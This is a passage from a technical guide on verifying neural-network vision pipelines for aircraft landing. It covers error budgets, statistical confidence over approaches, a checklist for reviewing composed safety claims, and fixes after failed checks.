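PnP's nonlinearity may add 0.3 m, though this figure still needs proof for corner errors of up to 2 pixels. The delay adds another 0.3 m, bringing the total to 2 m.

As before, the autopilot removes 20% of the estimated offset each second. If the offset is 3 m and the estimate is off by 2 m, the offset one second later is at most 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 m. The sideways speed is at most 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 1 m/s, the value assumed in the timing row.

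The vision stages assume that the aircraft is in the corridor, and the autopilot keeps it there only if the vision stages work. The argument is sound despite this apparent circularity, because an error at one moment affects only later positions. Li and colleagues faced the same issue with their perception contracts and began with a crude overestimate of where the aircraft could go.

The largest gap is between single images and the whole approach. The autopilot needs accurate estimates everywhere in the corridor, and the two network proofs cover only brightness changes to recorded images. Statistics can partly bridge this. At 70 m/s and six frames per second, the 440 m take about 38 frames. Suppose both proofs succeeded on every frame of 299 independent approaches, flown with the complete system in control. The joined claim would then be:

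With 95% confidence, at least 99% of approaches under the sampled conditions stay within 3 m of the centreline from 1,000 m to 560 m before the threshold.

At three minutes per image, the keypoint proofs alone would take about 25 days on one machine. Even then, the claim is far weaker than the one-in-a-million limits for touchdown, and it does not cover changes in brightness, which would alter the estimates and therefore the path and every later image. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) describes this problem for chains of learned components in general. One component's output can change the next one's input, so a separate average bound for each component is not enough.

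The same problem arises within one frame. If the detector succeeds on 99% of images and the keypoint network succeeds on 99% of crops from labelled boxes, the two in sequence may still succeed on fewer than 98% of images. To support the 98% figure, the keypoint network has to be tested on crops that the detector produced. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise requires engineers to preserve the statistical assumptions behind probabilistic guarantees when combining those guarantees.

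### Reviewing a joined claim

A reviewer should first compare each guarantee with the next assumption, including the units. Six further checks catch errors that can survive that comparison.

1. Find out where the tolerance came from. If it is a round number with no landing limit behind it, or appears only after the results, somebody may have chosen it to suit the verifier. The 1,000 m limit in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* is five times the chain's median error on clean images. Input sets need the same check. Kouvaros and colleagues picked perturbation sizes that spanned the change from proofs to counterexamples, which is sensible for exploring a network but does not make those sizes a requirement.

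2. Ask which image the pixels belong to. The warning sign is a pixel tolerance without an image size. Two pixels of Boeing's reduced image, for example, are 71 camera columns.

3. Look for the error on clean images. It is missing if the paper measures change only from the network's own output. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* avoids this by measuring from the true position.

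4. Compare the denominator with the number of images at the start. At a tenth of the pose limits, Luo and Liu's verified rate of 10.3% counts only the eligible images, and their proofs cover just 5% of the original 200. They print the counts, so readers can work this out. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their table of errors because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. A safety claim needs that runway more than any other. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* keeps such failures in the count by scoring a missed runway as an error of 5,000 m.

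5. Convert rates per frame into rates per approach. A percentage with no duration attached is the sign. Cohen and colleagues' detector passed on 94.4% of images at a brightness change of 0.004. If failures were independent, it would pass on all 38 frames in only 11% of approaches.

6. Label every link as proved, statistical or tested, and give the chain its weakest label. Words such as "sampled" or "calibrated" in any link rule out calling the chain proved. Li and colleagues describe their landing system as proven to meet its requirement under the conditions they identified, although they had only sampled whether the vision system conformed to the contract.

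Running the whole chain from image to position, as *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* does, can then expose a mismatch that nobody noticed on paper. Any failure would show that at least one link or interface is wrong.

### What to change after a failed check

When the joined claim fails, the first step is to find the stage responsible. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) joins contracts for the perception, planning and tracking software of a car waiting for its turn to drive. When guarantees for the whole car fail, the method traces the failure to the responsible component. In the example, perception had failed to detect the other cars.

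Loosening the autopilot's demand often takes the least work. In the specification above, the aircraft would still stay within 3 m if the camera error were 3 m instead of 2 m. The sideways speed could then reach 1.2 m/s and the delay would add 0.36 m, so the joint keypoint limit could rise from 1.4 m to 2.3 m without changing the networks. This works only where the landing budget has room, and it has almost none near touchdown.

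Adding keypoints helps a worst-case proof less than it helps average accuracy. A new keypoint beside an existing one averages out random errors, but the proof must cover the case where both are wrong in the same direction, so the worst-case pose error stays the same. Keypoints far from the existing ones, or attitude measurements from another instrument, reduce the worst-case error more.

The natural response to a real counterexample is to retrain the network. Cohen and colleagues point out that their bound on IoU takes little enough computation to use during training, so a detector could learn to satisfy the property. Engineers would then have to repeat the proofs for the retrained network. If it meets the same guarantee, the proofs for the other networks still hold.

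Narrowing the operating range works only if the aircraft can detect when it has left that range. Balduzzi and colleagues' sample requirements limit the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness to ranges that ordinary software can check on every frame, but "no glare" is much harder to check. It may also be unclear which part of the range to cut. Cohen and colleagues' detector was least stable far from the runway, whereas in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, the full chain was most sensitive to roll close to the runway. At distances below 2,600 m, the search could make over 90% of images fail when allowed about 15 degrees of roll, compared with about 30 degrees further out.

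If none of this is enough, the designer can add a monitor and weaken the guarantee from "the estimate is accurate" to "the estimate is accurate or the system rejects it". Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the assumptions they derive for a network as monitors in flight. The designer then has to prove that the autopilot is still safe when some estimates are missing, and show how often the monitor accepts an inaccurate one.
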